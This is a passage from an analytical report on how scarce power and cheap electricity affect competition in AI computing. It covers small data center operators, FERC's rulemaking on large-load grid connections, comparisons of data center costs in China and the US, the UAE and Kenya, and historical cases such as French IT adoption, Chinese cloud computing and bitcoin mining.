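The equipment comes in small sizes. Pandey and colleagues describe gas engines of 3 to 5 MW and fuel cell units of 325 kW, and crews can install the fuel cells within weeks. A 5 MW engine would cost $8.5 million to $10 million. But a 5 MW data center that relies on one engine needs a second in case the first breaks down, so it must buy twice the capacity it uses. The 200 MW data centers in the examples bought only 35% to 43% extra. A small operator also has less money for a deposit and less influence over a manufacturer with a full order book.

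Perault (2025) argues in *Speed-to-Power* that energy could become a lasting barrier to competition. Hyperscalers can sign long contracts on favorable terms and take up a region's future supply, while startups face volatile prices and long waits. He proposes that startups pool their purchases of electricity and that large customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, and he offers no data on startups that failed to get power.

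His argument applies best to companies that want to build data centers, including neoclouds. A startup that rents 100 chips doesn't need its own power contract. Scarce power harms it indirectly, by limiting the supply of chips to rent, which raises the rental price.

### Who pays for large new connections?

If a utility builds a substation for a hyperscaler's data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, universities and small businesses pay part of it. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers. McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* says the orders aim to make access easier for large loads and to protect other customers from the costs those loads cause. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause”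 Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders didn't change any rules by themselves.

Progress since then has been uneven. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had proposed that new data centers either bring matching new generation or accept power cuts when supply runs short. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, finding that the power cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

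On November 16, the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generation, and clearer information about costs. FERC has yet to decide on these proposals, so it remains unsettled who will pay in most regions.

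The details will determine whether such rules help small operators. Charging each customer for the upgrades it causes protects small businesses from paying for hyperscalers' upgrades. Requiring every applicant to finance a power plant or post a large guarantee would favor companies that can raise billions of dollars. Size thresholds can reduce this problem. For example, a separate FERC rulemaking on faster connections covers only loads above 20 MW.

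A proposal in Works in Progress would replace part of the first-come, first-served queue with auctions in which developers bid for faster studies. The proposal is mainly about power plants, but a similar auction for data centers would favor the operators that value each megawatt most. A small operator that earns as much per megawatt as a hyperscaler could afford the same bid per megawatt if it could borrow the money.

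### Efficiency at a site with limited power

When an operator can't get more power, energy efficiency determines how much computing its site can do:

*operations per second = (power in watts / overhead ratio) × operations per joule*

If operations per joule double while the overhead ratio for cooling and other losses stays constant, the same power connection supports twice as much computing. Halving the energy per operation lowers the full cost of computing by only a few percent where power is readily available. Where power is limited, the same improvement can add as much computing as a second data center, without the wait for another connection.

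Better cooling has a similar effect. An older site that lowered its overhead ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 could run a third more computing equipment on the same connection. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* adds that a chip's peak speed matters less than how much work it sustains, because chips also use power while they wait for data.

But the owner has to be able to buy the chips. A small operator with a 1 MW connection can power about 600 H100s, since each draws up to 1.68 kW including its share of other equipment and cooling. Nvidia's newer B200 should produce about 2.8 times as many tokens per watt. If its supporting equipment draws power in the same proportion, the site can power 52 servers with eight B200s each. The servers would cost about $31 million at $600,000 each, while the site's electricity would cost no more than about $730,000 a year at 8.34 cents per kWh.

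Most small operators would run out of money for chips long before they ran out of power. Efficient chips most benefit owners with large, full sites and enough capital to replace their hardware. Better software is more accessible because it raises a full site's output without new chips.

### Spare capacity and flexible demand

Small operators can have an advantage, because a few megawatts may fit into spare capacity that is too small for a hyperscaler. The 8 MW that xAI could draw in Memphis was far too little for its plans, but it would run about 4,800 H100s, more than most universities could afford. There is little evidence on how often small operators find such capacity or how much faster they get connected. A small site may also have to wait if a line in its region is overloaded.

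Data centers can also connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could support another 76 GW of demand if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with all the cuts made at peak times. Long and Lee (2025) estimate in *Bridging the Gap* that the grid has 76 to 126 GW of spare power for customers that can pause for a few hours at a time.

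Occasional pauses cost little compared with a delay. In Epoch AI's model, leaving the equipment idle for 0.25% of the year would waste about $20 million, or about 3% of the cost of one idle month. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes arrangements in which a data center sharply cuts its demand 1% to 5% of the time. Even a complete shutdown for 5% of the year would waste about $400 million, the same as an 18-day delay.

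Texas introduced two kinds of flexible connection in July 2026:

- A data center with its own new power plant can accept a limit on what it takes from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW site might never draw more than 100 MW.
- A data center without a power plant can connect at full size if the grid operator may turn it down when lines are overloaded. A 150 MW site, for example, might have to drop to 100 MW until the operator builds more lines.

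In 2025, Google agreed with two utilities to reduce its data centers' demand at peak times, and the developer Aligned said it would pay for a large battery to get a site running sooner, according to Canary Media. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) concludes that flexible connections can be faster, but finds no evidence yet that Texas's new practice of studying requests in batches has helped. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow the spread of flexible demand.

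A university that trains models overnight could pause its work fairly easily, but a small company that answers customers' requests from a single site could not. A hyperscaler may be able to move its customers' requests to another data center, so flexible connections won't necessarily favor small operators.

### How long will power be scarce?

Epoch AI thinks that power constrains AI less than many people believe. Ostrovsky acknowledges that grid connections have been a bottleneck, but expects US supply "probably" to keep up with demand. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for gas turbines, solar panels or batteries. Epoch AI has found that the record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so companies have been able to find large amounts of power.

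Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more pessimistic about the grid. They project that by 2027 it will have no spare capacity for new large customers after meeting peak demand and required reserves. Yet they expect data center construction to keep accelerating, with on-site power supplying well over half of new US sites from 2028. They and Epoch AI mostly agree that large operators will get power, but disagree about how much of it the grid will supply.

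Neither view implies that small operators can get power as easily as large ones. Epoch AI's argument depends on operators being able to pay a premium for early power, and a premium that is trivial for a hyperscaler can be prohibitive for a heavily indebted neocloud. If anyone could get a connection within months, large companies would lose that advantage. But they would keep their cheaper capital and their priority with chipmakers, and they could grow faster. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy for them.

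Small actors who rent chips would still benefit if data centers got power sooner. When owners have no spare chips, cheaper electricity leaves the rent unchanged, but a new power connection lowers it by putting more chips on the market. At a price elasticity of 1.1, adding 1.8% more capacity would cut rents by 1.6%, the most that halving the electricity price could save someone who rents an H100. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by 1.8% in six days. If new chips sit idle because they lack power, connecting every new data center a week earlier would save renters at least as much as halving the electricity price.

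## Do countries with cheap electricity gain AI capability?

Cheap electricity can help a country attract data centers but does little to help it obtain chips, control them or develop competitive models. Chinese industry pays about a third less for power than American industry. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

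A country can host a data center, own the chips in it, decide who uses them, or train competitive models on them. It can do one of these without the others. If an American company fills a building in Norway with its own chips and rents them to a developer in California, Norway only hosts them. The price of electricity mainly affects hosting, because a data center must get its electricity locally, while chips, money and engineers can come from abroad.

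### A 400-megawatt site in China and in the United States

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates what it costs to build a 400 MW data center and run it for three years. The American site uses Nvidia's GB200 racks. Export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China, so the Chinese site uses either Huawei's CloudMatrix384 or Nvidia's older H200, which the US government has agreed to allow into China.

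Cooling, ordinary processors and storage use part of the 400 MW, which leaves 312 MW for AI systems. That is enough to power 2,154 GB200 racks at 145 kW each, or 520 CloudMatrix systems at about 600 kW each. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so ChinaTalk bases each system's training speed on how fast its memory can deliver data. The table gives this speed in petaFLOPS (10^15 operations a second). The totals and the last row are calculated from ChinaTalk's figures.

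| | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei | China, Nvidia H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | $4.00 billion | $2.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Hardware | $5.60 billion | $4.16 billion | $13.83 billion |
| Electricity (9 or 6 cents per kWh) | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.35 billion | $6.97 billion | $16.64 billion |
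| Computing speed | 248,000 petaFLOPS | 128,000 petaFLOPS | 227,000 petaFLOPS |
| Cost per petaFLOPS | $42,000 | $55,000 | $73,000 |

(The electricity bills follow from the two power prices. ChinaTalk's own figures are slightly further apart, at just under $600 million and about $350 million.)

The Huawei site costs a third less than the American one but does only about half as much computing, so each unit of computing costs about 31% more. Cheap power hardly narrows that gap. The gap would be 34% if the Huawei site's power cost as much as the American site's, and it would still be 24% if the Huawei site's power were free.

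China's low power price doesn't make up for the extra electricity that Huawei's chips need. Both sites draw the same amount of power, but the Chinese site gets only 52% as much computing from each kWh as the American one. The electricity for a given amount of computing therefore costs about 30% more in China. The Chinese power price would have to fall from 6 cents to 4.6 cents per kWh to make that cost equal at both sites.

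By ChinaTalk's own totals, computing costs about 75% more at the Chinese site with H200s than at the American one, which contradicts its conclusion that the H200 could give China about as much computing per dollar as the United States. Much of the difference comes from the assumed price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, which is more per chip than the newer GB200 costs. Even at $322,500, the low end of ChinaTalk's range, computing at the H200 site would cost about 36% more.

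Hardware prices are the weakest part of the estimate, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt would put the American site at $20 billion before electricity, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate. The estimate for the Huawei site is probably too low by a similar factor. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a real Huawei data center at $6.4 billion for 170 MW of computing equipment. With both estimates raised, the Chinese site still costs roughly 30% more per unit of computing, and electricity matters even less.

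### A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia

Cheap power makes it less expensive for China to run its own, less efficient chips at the Horinger site, but the yearly saving is small compared with the cost of building the site. Its Huawei chips provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s. The site uses 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.4 kW for an H100 and its supporting equipment. If the site ran like the data center in Epoch AI's cost model and paid the average Chinese industrial price of 6 cents per kWh, its electricity would cost about $72 million a year, or about 1% of what the site cost to build.

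Huawei, a Chinese company, owns the chips, so it decides who uses them, and no foreign government can order it to switch them off. But the site has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's main problem is chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

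Chinese companies also get smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Legal imports have been slower than ChinaTalk's scenario assumes, partly because Beijing has held them up. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips would fill two and a half of ChinaTalk's 400 MW sites.

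### Why some Chinese models cost so little to train

Chinese developers have nevertheless trained strong models for little money, which might suggest that they benefit from cheap inputs such as power. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tests this explanation. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost an estimated $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.4 million. Training cost is the number of operations multiplied by the cost of each operation, so the gap has two parts:

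*63 ≈ 115 × 0.55*

GPT-4.5 took 115 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3, but each operation cost about 45% less. DeepSeek's cost advantage therefore came entirely from doing less computing.

The paper also compares the cost per operation of 18 American and Chinese models, using data from Epoch AI. A billion billion operations cost $2.41 on average in China and $2.25 in the United States. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.228), so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

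The paper concludes that the 63-fold gap comes from architecture. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about an 18-fold reduction from using them all.

For this one pair of models, the evidence against input prices as the explanation is fairly good, but the evidence for architecture is weaker. A factor of 18 leaves a factor of more than six unexplained, and OpenAI may have chosen to train a much larger model or use more data. A fair test of architecture would compare models of equal capability.

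The test on 18 models is also too small to detect an effect of cheap power. Energy makes up about 9% of the cost of a leading training run, so cutting the price of power by a third would lower the cost of an operation by only 3%. The Chinese average was 7% higher. The paper suggests that export controls may have pushed Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

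### Which countries host AI chips

Few countries host AI data centers. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines where nine cloud companies have their data centers, where each company is based, and who makes the chips. The companies are from the United States, China and Europe, and together they have about 70% of the global market.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centers) had AI chips, and that these were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training AI models, and the other nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The table shows these results alongside the number of cloud regions each country's companies operate, which comes from The Decoder's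 *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies operate worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European companies) |
| Other countries | 57 | Not covered |

American companies operate at least 61 AI regions outside the United States, and foreign companies operate at least 21 of the EU's 27 AI regions. By the strictest definition, which requires both local data centers and local owners, only the United States, China and a few European countries control their own AI computing. Nearly all of them still depend on Nvidia for chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

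These counts don't show how much computing each country has. A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. The OECD's *AI compute*, a database that uses a similar method, puts a location in its top category if it offers even one type of chip suitable for training, including Nvidia's A100 from 2020. A country in that category may still be far from being able to train a leading model. The Oxford census also leaves out small local clouds, so it probably understates how much computing some countries own.

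*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, using investment as a rough measure of size. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value and 56% of the value of projects intended for AI. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of the value.

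Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for projects making up 36% of the value. Without those projects, the American share would have been about three-quarters. The data end in 2024, before the largest recent projects outside the United States.

The operator's nationality matters because both the host country and the operator's home country can claim authority over a data center. The host country can regulate what happens on its territory, but the United States and China also have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Norway has both American and Chinese operators, so three governments may have some legal claim over data centers there.

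### The Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone further than almost any other country in using energy to attract AI. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. According to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026), the first two buildings, with 200 MW, were complete by December 2026.

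A low power price is a small part of what attracts data centers to a country. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 200 MW site costs about $1.7 billion a year, and lowering the power price by one cent per kWh saves $14 million, less than 1% of that cost. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive countries for data centers, largely because big projects move fastest there, and treats energy costs as secondary.

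Emirati companies own much of the project, but they can't use it however they want. The American government announced that US companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them throughout the region. Access to chips has also come with political conditions. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

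The UAE does gain something from its position. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to export AI services as a business. Lee's (2026) *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* reports that OpenAI has also signed agreements with Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government.

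But a large site can become a military target. After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace it with a network of smaller, fortified sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, citing Reuters).

### What holds back a poorer country

Kenya gets much of its electricity from geothermal plants, which need no fuel and run day and night. American and Chinese companies both operate data centers there, according to Richardson and colleagues. Yet the Oxford census found that none of the nine large cloud providers had AI chips in Kenya.

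Capital is a much larger obstacle than the price of electricity. A 10 MW data center would cost about $85 million a year in Epoch AI's model, and free electricity would save only $6 million of that. The owner would have to pay most of the rest in foreign currency, because the chips and servers are imported.

Free electricity would cut the cost of a data center by only 7%, and higher financing costs could cancel that saving. With servers paid off over five years, a data center whose investors demand a return of 15% a year costs at least 11% more than one whose investors accept 7%.

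Grid reliability matters almost as much. If a site has free electricity but loses power 7% of the time, or about 26 days a year, an hour of computing there costs as much as at a site that pays the US price and never loses power. If electricity is half the US price, about 13 days of outages a year cancel the saving. Backup generators can keep a site running during outages, but they add to the cost.

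Skills and political access are harder to measure in dollars. Developers who can't get enough computing power at home may move abroad, leaving fewer people in the country who can run a data center or train a model. Some African policymakers are reportedly negotiating with Huawei to convert existing data centers to Chinese AI chips. That would provide computing power without the need for American approval, but Huawei already has too few chips for its customers in China.

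### Is hosting worth it without control?

A data center brings the host country some income even if foreigners control it, but few permanent jobs. ChinaTalk puts the staff of Microsoft's 400 MW site in Wisconsin at about 500 and notes that other sites need only dozens to a hundred people. The host country also has to supply the electricity, land and water.

Supporters of hosting data centers argue that it gives a country influence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries can gain leverage by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI industry, such as energy, without controlling the rest. Hawkins and colleagues add that local data centers can make a country's supply of computing more secure. In a crisis, a government can send inspectors to a data center on its own territory but not to one abroad.

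A host country's leverage depends on how easily the data center's owner could go elsewhere. A low power price gives the host little leverage, since an owner who moved to a country with average prices would lose only a few percent. The ability to supply a gigawatt quickly gives it much more, because few places can do that. The host also gains some leverage once the chips are installed, since moving them is expensive, but the foreign operator can still refuse to replace them when they become outdated.

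Many countries may gain more from using AI than from hosting it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries that don't already lead in AI. A country doesn't need a local data center to use a model. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing a 100-page document costs about a third of a cent, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. But a foreign company or government can withdraw access to the model.

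Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it will depend on others but uses several suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. A host government could also bargain for a share of the computing before it grants a large power connection. A tenth of a 200 MW site could power about 12,000 H100s, and a contract could reserve them for local researchers and companies.

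## What happened when computing and power got cheaper before?

In France in the 1990s and 2000s, when most firms bought and ran their own systems, cheaper computing shifted sales toward large firms. Later, when firms could rent software over the internet, small and young firms gained more. Cheap power strongly influenced where bitcoin was mined, but a few owners and operators kept control of the industry.

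### Cheaper computers in France

Between 1990 and 2015, the cost of using computing equipment in France fell by more than half relative to the cost of other equipment. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2020) examines which firms benefited from cheaper information technology.

Their explanation is that a firm gets harder to run as it grows. A baker with one shop knows what is in the storeroom, but a chain with 500 shops needs software that connects purchasing, stock, accounts and staffing. Large firms therefore spend a larger share of their budget on IT, and they save more when its price falls.

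Suppose IT makes up 2% of independent bakers' costs and 6% of a bakery chain's, and the price of IT halves. IT is a poor substitute for ovens and staff, so everyone keeps using about the same amount of it. The independents' costs fall by 1% and the chain's by 3%. If each started with half the market, prices fall in line with costs, and a 1% price difference changes their relative sales by 4%, the chain's share rises from 50% to 52%. The independents end up with lower costs but a smaller share of the market.

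The data come from tax records and surveys of French firms from 1990 to 2007. They include about 15 million yearly records, 2.4 million of which have figures on software. Firms with more than 5,000 workers invested about €200 more per worker in software each year than firms with up to five workers. The average investment across all firms was €27 per worker. Within an industry, a firm with twice the output of another used roughly 15% to 32% more IT relative to its other inputs.

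Larger firms could be more IT-intensive simply because good software makes firms grow. To test this, Lashkari and colleagues studied exporters whose sales rose because of higher demand abroad, and found that these firms became more IT-intensive.

They then put their estimates into a model of the economy and lowered the price of IT from its 1990 level to its 2007 level. The model produced about half of the actual rise in the sales share of the top 1% and top 5% of firms. When they removed the link between firm size and IT use, the effects were about half as large. The version published in 2024 concludes that falling IT prices can explain "much of" the change in concentration. This result comes from a model in which only the price of IT changes, so it is less certain than the link between firm size and IT use, which is visible in the data.

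Evidence from the United States is similar. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* uses Census data on about 5,000 firms and finds that greater IT investment was associated with higher sales and more concentrated markets, but had smaller and less clear effects on employment. The paper suggests that IT lets a firm copy the routines of its best site to all its other sites.

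In the French model, large firms gain because their costs fall, while their markups stay the same. This kind of concentration can leave customers better off.

The French result applies less to chatbot subscriptions than to AI systems that a firm has to build around its own records and procedures, where large firms again have an advantage. It also involves a far larger price change than cheaper electricity could cause, since even free electricity would lower the full cost of AI computing by only about 7%.

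### Renting computing in China

Cloud computing turned part of this fixed cost into a monthly bill, so a firm no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether it would have customers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that the cloud appealed to small, young firms, unlike earlier technologies, which larger and older firms had usually adopted first.

*The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) studies a sudden fall in the price of rented computing. In 2013, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced cloud services in China through local partners, several Chinese providers started up, and a price war followed.

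Lu and colleagues compared 89 industries before and after 2013, using a register of all Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018. Each firm has to register a description of its business, so they measured an industry's exposure to the cloud by the share of firms whose 2012 description contained words such as "online", "hosting" or "software". They measured exposure to AI the same way, with words such as "algorithms", "machine learning" and "automation". If cheap computing mattered, the more exposed industries should have changed more after 2013.

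The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure, which is a typical difference between industries.

| | More exposed to the cloud | More exposed to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of new firms | +13% to +25% | No significant change |
| Chance that a small firm closes | +18% | +1% |
| Chance that a medium-sized firm closes | +14% | −5% |
| Chance that a large firm closes | +12% | −22% |
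| Concentration of sales | −19% to −28% | +10% to +14% |

The last row uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Ten equal firms give an index of 0.10. One firm with 55% of the market and nine with 5% each give 0.325.

As the price of computing fell, concentration decreased in one group of industries and increased in the other. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to what firms needed besides computing. An online shop could rent almost everything it needed, but a firm that wanted to use AI also needed data and specialists, which large firms could better afford. In a separate check on listed companies, fixed assets fell relative to income after firms adopted the cloud and rose after they adopted AI.

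In the cloud industries, the effects on small firms' entry, survival and market share differed. Many more firms started, but the chance of closing rose more for small firms than for big ones. Average sales per firm fell by 14%. Cheap computing made it easier to open a business, which increased competition and made survival harder. The number of new firms alone would therefore overstate how much each one benefited.

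The results for AI need more caution than those for the cloud. Most industries with high AI exposure but low cloud exposure were in manufacturing, and the list of words included "automation", so the study partly measures the effects of factory automation. Its data end years before firms could pay to use a language model by the token. The Chinese government also began to promote both technologies in 2013 and encouraged small firms to use the cloud, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate.

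### Which small firms gained from the cloud?

Caldarola and Fontanelli (2024), in *Scaling Up to the Cloud*, used French surveys from 2016 and 2018 to compare the growth of firms that paid for cloud services with that of firms that did not. All had at least ten employees. The comparison covers five years of sales growth and takes account of age, industry, region and several other characteristics. Cloud users grew faster, and the difference was largest among small firms:

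| Firm's position by sales | Extra growth of cloud users over five years |
| --- | --- |
| 10th percentile (small) | About 15% |
| Median | About 12% |
| 90th percentile (large) | About 6% |

Small firms' advantage came entirely from rented software, such as programs for accounting or customer records. Rented storage and processing power were also associated with faster growth, but about equally for firms of every size. Even with rented software, small firms gained more than larger ones only if they already used other digital technologies.

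The study measures cloud use at the end of the five years, so some firms may have bought cloud services because they were growing. To address this, Caldarola and Fontanelli used differences in how often lightning strikes each area. Frequent strikes damage networks and slow the spread of broadband, so firms in stormy places are less likely to use the cloud for reasons that have little to do with their prospects. With this method, the effect is also larger for small firms. But the estimates are several times higher than those from the simple comparison, and Caldarola and Fontanelli treat their magnitude with caution.

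*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) covers more than 26,000 US manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Plants up to five years old gained more from outsourced IT services than older plants did, and spending on these services improved the young plants' chances of survival. Buying their own IT equipment early on reduced those chances, although the young plants that survived became more productive with it. The gains from outsourcing became significant only after 2009, when cloud services were ready for ordinary businesses.

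Jin and McElheran find that uncertainty explains this better than size or a lack of money. About half of new businesses fail within five years, and a firm that rents can cancel when its plans change. New plants of established companies also gained when they entered an industry new to their owner.

Jin and McElheran's finding on survival seems to contradict the Chinese one, but the two studies make different comparisons. Jin and McElheran compare plants that spend different amounts on rented IT, while Lu and colleagues compare whole industries, in which cheap computing also brings in more competitors. Renting IT can improve one firm's chances of survival even if its spread through an industry makes survival harder for all the firms in it.

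Subscribing to a finished AI product resembles renting software, while renting a chip resembles renting processing power. The French evidence suggests that cheaper chips alone would give small firms no special advantage, and that these firms would benefit most when someone else turns the chips into a usable product. They would still need staff who can fit that product into the business.

### Bitcoin mining

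Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, unlike the French and Chinese cases. Miners use specialized chips to compete at solving puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new coins and fees. Electricity can make up most of the cost of mining (80% in Hull and Sattath's example).

The network makes the puzzles harder as more computing joins, so the total reward stays about the same. If the reward is worth R a day and each unit of computing costs c a day, new miners keep joining until costs use up the whole reward:

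*total computing = R / c*

Suppose a unit of mining capacity costs $1.00 a day, of which 80 cents is electricity, and the power price halves for most miners. Their cost falls to 60 cents, so total computing rises by two-thirds and each unit earns only 60 cents. A miner who still pays the old price now spends 80 cents on electricity to earn 60, and has to switch off or move. If electricity were 7% of the cost, as in an AI data center, halving its price for most operators would lower their cost from $1.00 to 96.5 cents. An operator who still paid the old price would lose 3.5 cents on each unit but would have no reason to switch off.

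Miners moved to cheap power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps mining from the internet addresses of participating miners, found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from about 15% in the dry season of 2020 to about 61% in the rainy season, when the province had surplus hydropower. Many miners returned to coal-powered regions such as Xinjiang when the rainy season ended.

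Mining also spread to other countries. China's share fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the US share rose from 4% to 17%. China then banned mining for reasons unrelated to the price of power. The ban caused the most abrupt change, and by August 2021 the United States had about 35%. These shares are approximate because the map they come from covers less than half of the network and miners can disguise their addresses.

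Ownership of mining capacity was far more concentrated than the map suggests. Makarov and Schoar, in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), traced payments from mining pools to individual miners and found that the top 10% of miners controlled 90% of capacity, and about 50 miners controlled almost half. Capacity had been highly concentrated for the previous five years, though it became less so after sharp rises in the price of bitcoin and more so when the price fell or the mining reward halved. A likely reason is that miners with expensive power take part when profits are high and drop out when profits are low.

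Mining pools help small miners stay in business, but they add another layer of control. A miner working alone with a thousandth of a percent of the network's computing power would win a round only about once every two years. In a pool, many miners combine their computing power and share the rewards, so each gets a small, steady income. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into the pool's blocks. In 2024, two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together had roughly half of the network's computing power. Miners can switch pools quickly, which limits what an operator can do with this control.

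Makarov and Schoar's data end before most of mining's move out of China, so they can't show whether ownership became less concentrated afterward. They show that a few owners held much of the capacity even though anyone could buy a machine and join. Cheap power drew mining to new places, possibly under the same owners.

AI data centers are much less mobile than cryptocurrency mines. A miner needs little more than power, machines and an ordinary internet connection, and has no customers who care where the machines are. An AI company has to consider its customers, expensive chips and network links. Mining is a better comparison for old AI chips, because power makes up most of their running cost. Owners who keep using these chips have good reason to move them to places with cheap electricity.

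### A model of AI adoption

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, predicts that the spread of AI among ordinary firms will follow both the French pattern and the cloud pattern, one after the other. In their model, firms differ in productivity, and each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. The most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt first.

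When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs and take sales from the rest, which raises concentration. But some smaller firms also find that AI is now worth the fixed cost, so they adopt it and win sales back.

A simple example shows how the balance can change. Adopting AI costs $50,000 a year, a large firm has other costs of $10 million, and a medium-sized one has $1 million. The saving, after paying for the AI itself, grows as AI gets cheaper:

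| Saving from AI | Large firm saves | Medium firm would save | Who adopts | Large firm's advantage in running costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Large firm | 2% |
| 4% | $400,000 | $40,000 | Large firm | 4% |
| 8% | $800,000 | $80,000 | Both | None |

A firm with costs of $100,000 would save only $8,000 in the last row and would still be left out.

In the full model, the sales share of the largest 10% of firms rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then falls. US adoption was already about 18% last winter and has risen since, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall. But their model, which they calibrated to that period, reproduces an adoption rate of only 15.2%. That puts the economy almost at the turning point, where a small error could change the prediction for the next few years.

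Large firms could keep their advantage for longer because they produce more data. Firooz and colleagues tested this by letting firms improve AI with their own data, and concentration still rose and then fell. They also cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing after the launch of Amazon's cloud favored large, data-rich firms, while better methods of processing raw data, such as those behind language models, helped smaller ones. This suggests that cheaper chips and better algorithms may have opposite effects on concentration.

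The record is consistent with a turning point but doesn't establish one. From 2010 to 2018, industries with faster growth in AI job advertisements became more concentrated. Growth one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. From 2019 to 2025, the link was close to zero. Both results cover fewer than 90 industries and use sales data from listed companies.

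Job advertisements also miss many small users, because a firm that subscribes to an AI service doesn't need to hire an AI engineer. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measuring who builds AI can lead to different conclusions from measuring who uses it. The weaker link after 2019 could mean that small firms were catching up, or that job advertisements had become a poorer measure of who uses AI.

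In the model, cheaper energy has much the same effect as better AI technology, with concentration first rising and then falling. But the model assumes that AI producers need only data and energy, and the weight it gives energy is also an assumption. Because it leaves out the cost of chips, it can't show how much cheaper power would matter in practice. It also predicts that cheaper AI raises average markups even when the largest firms lose market share, so customers may not receive all of the savings.

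### What decided who gained

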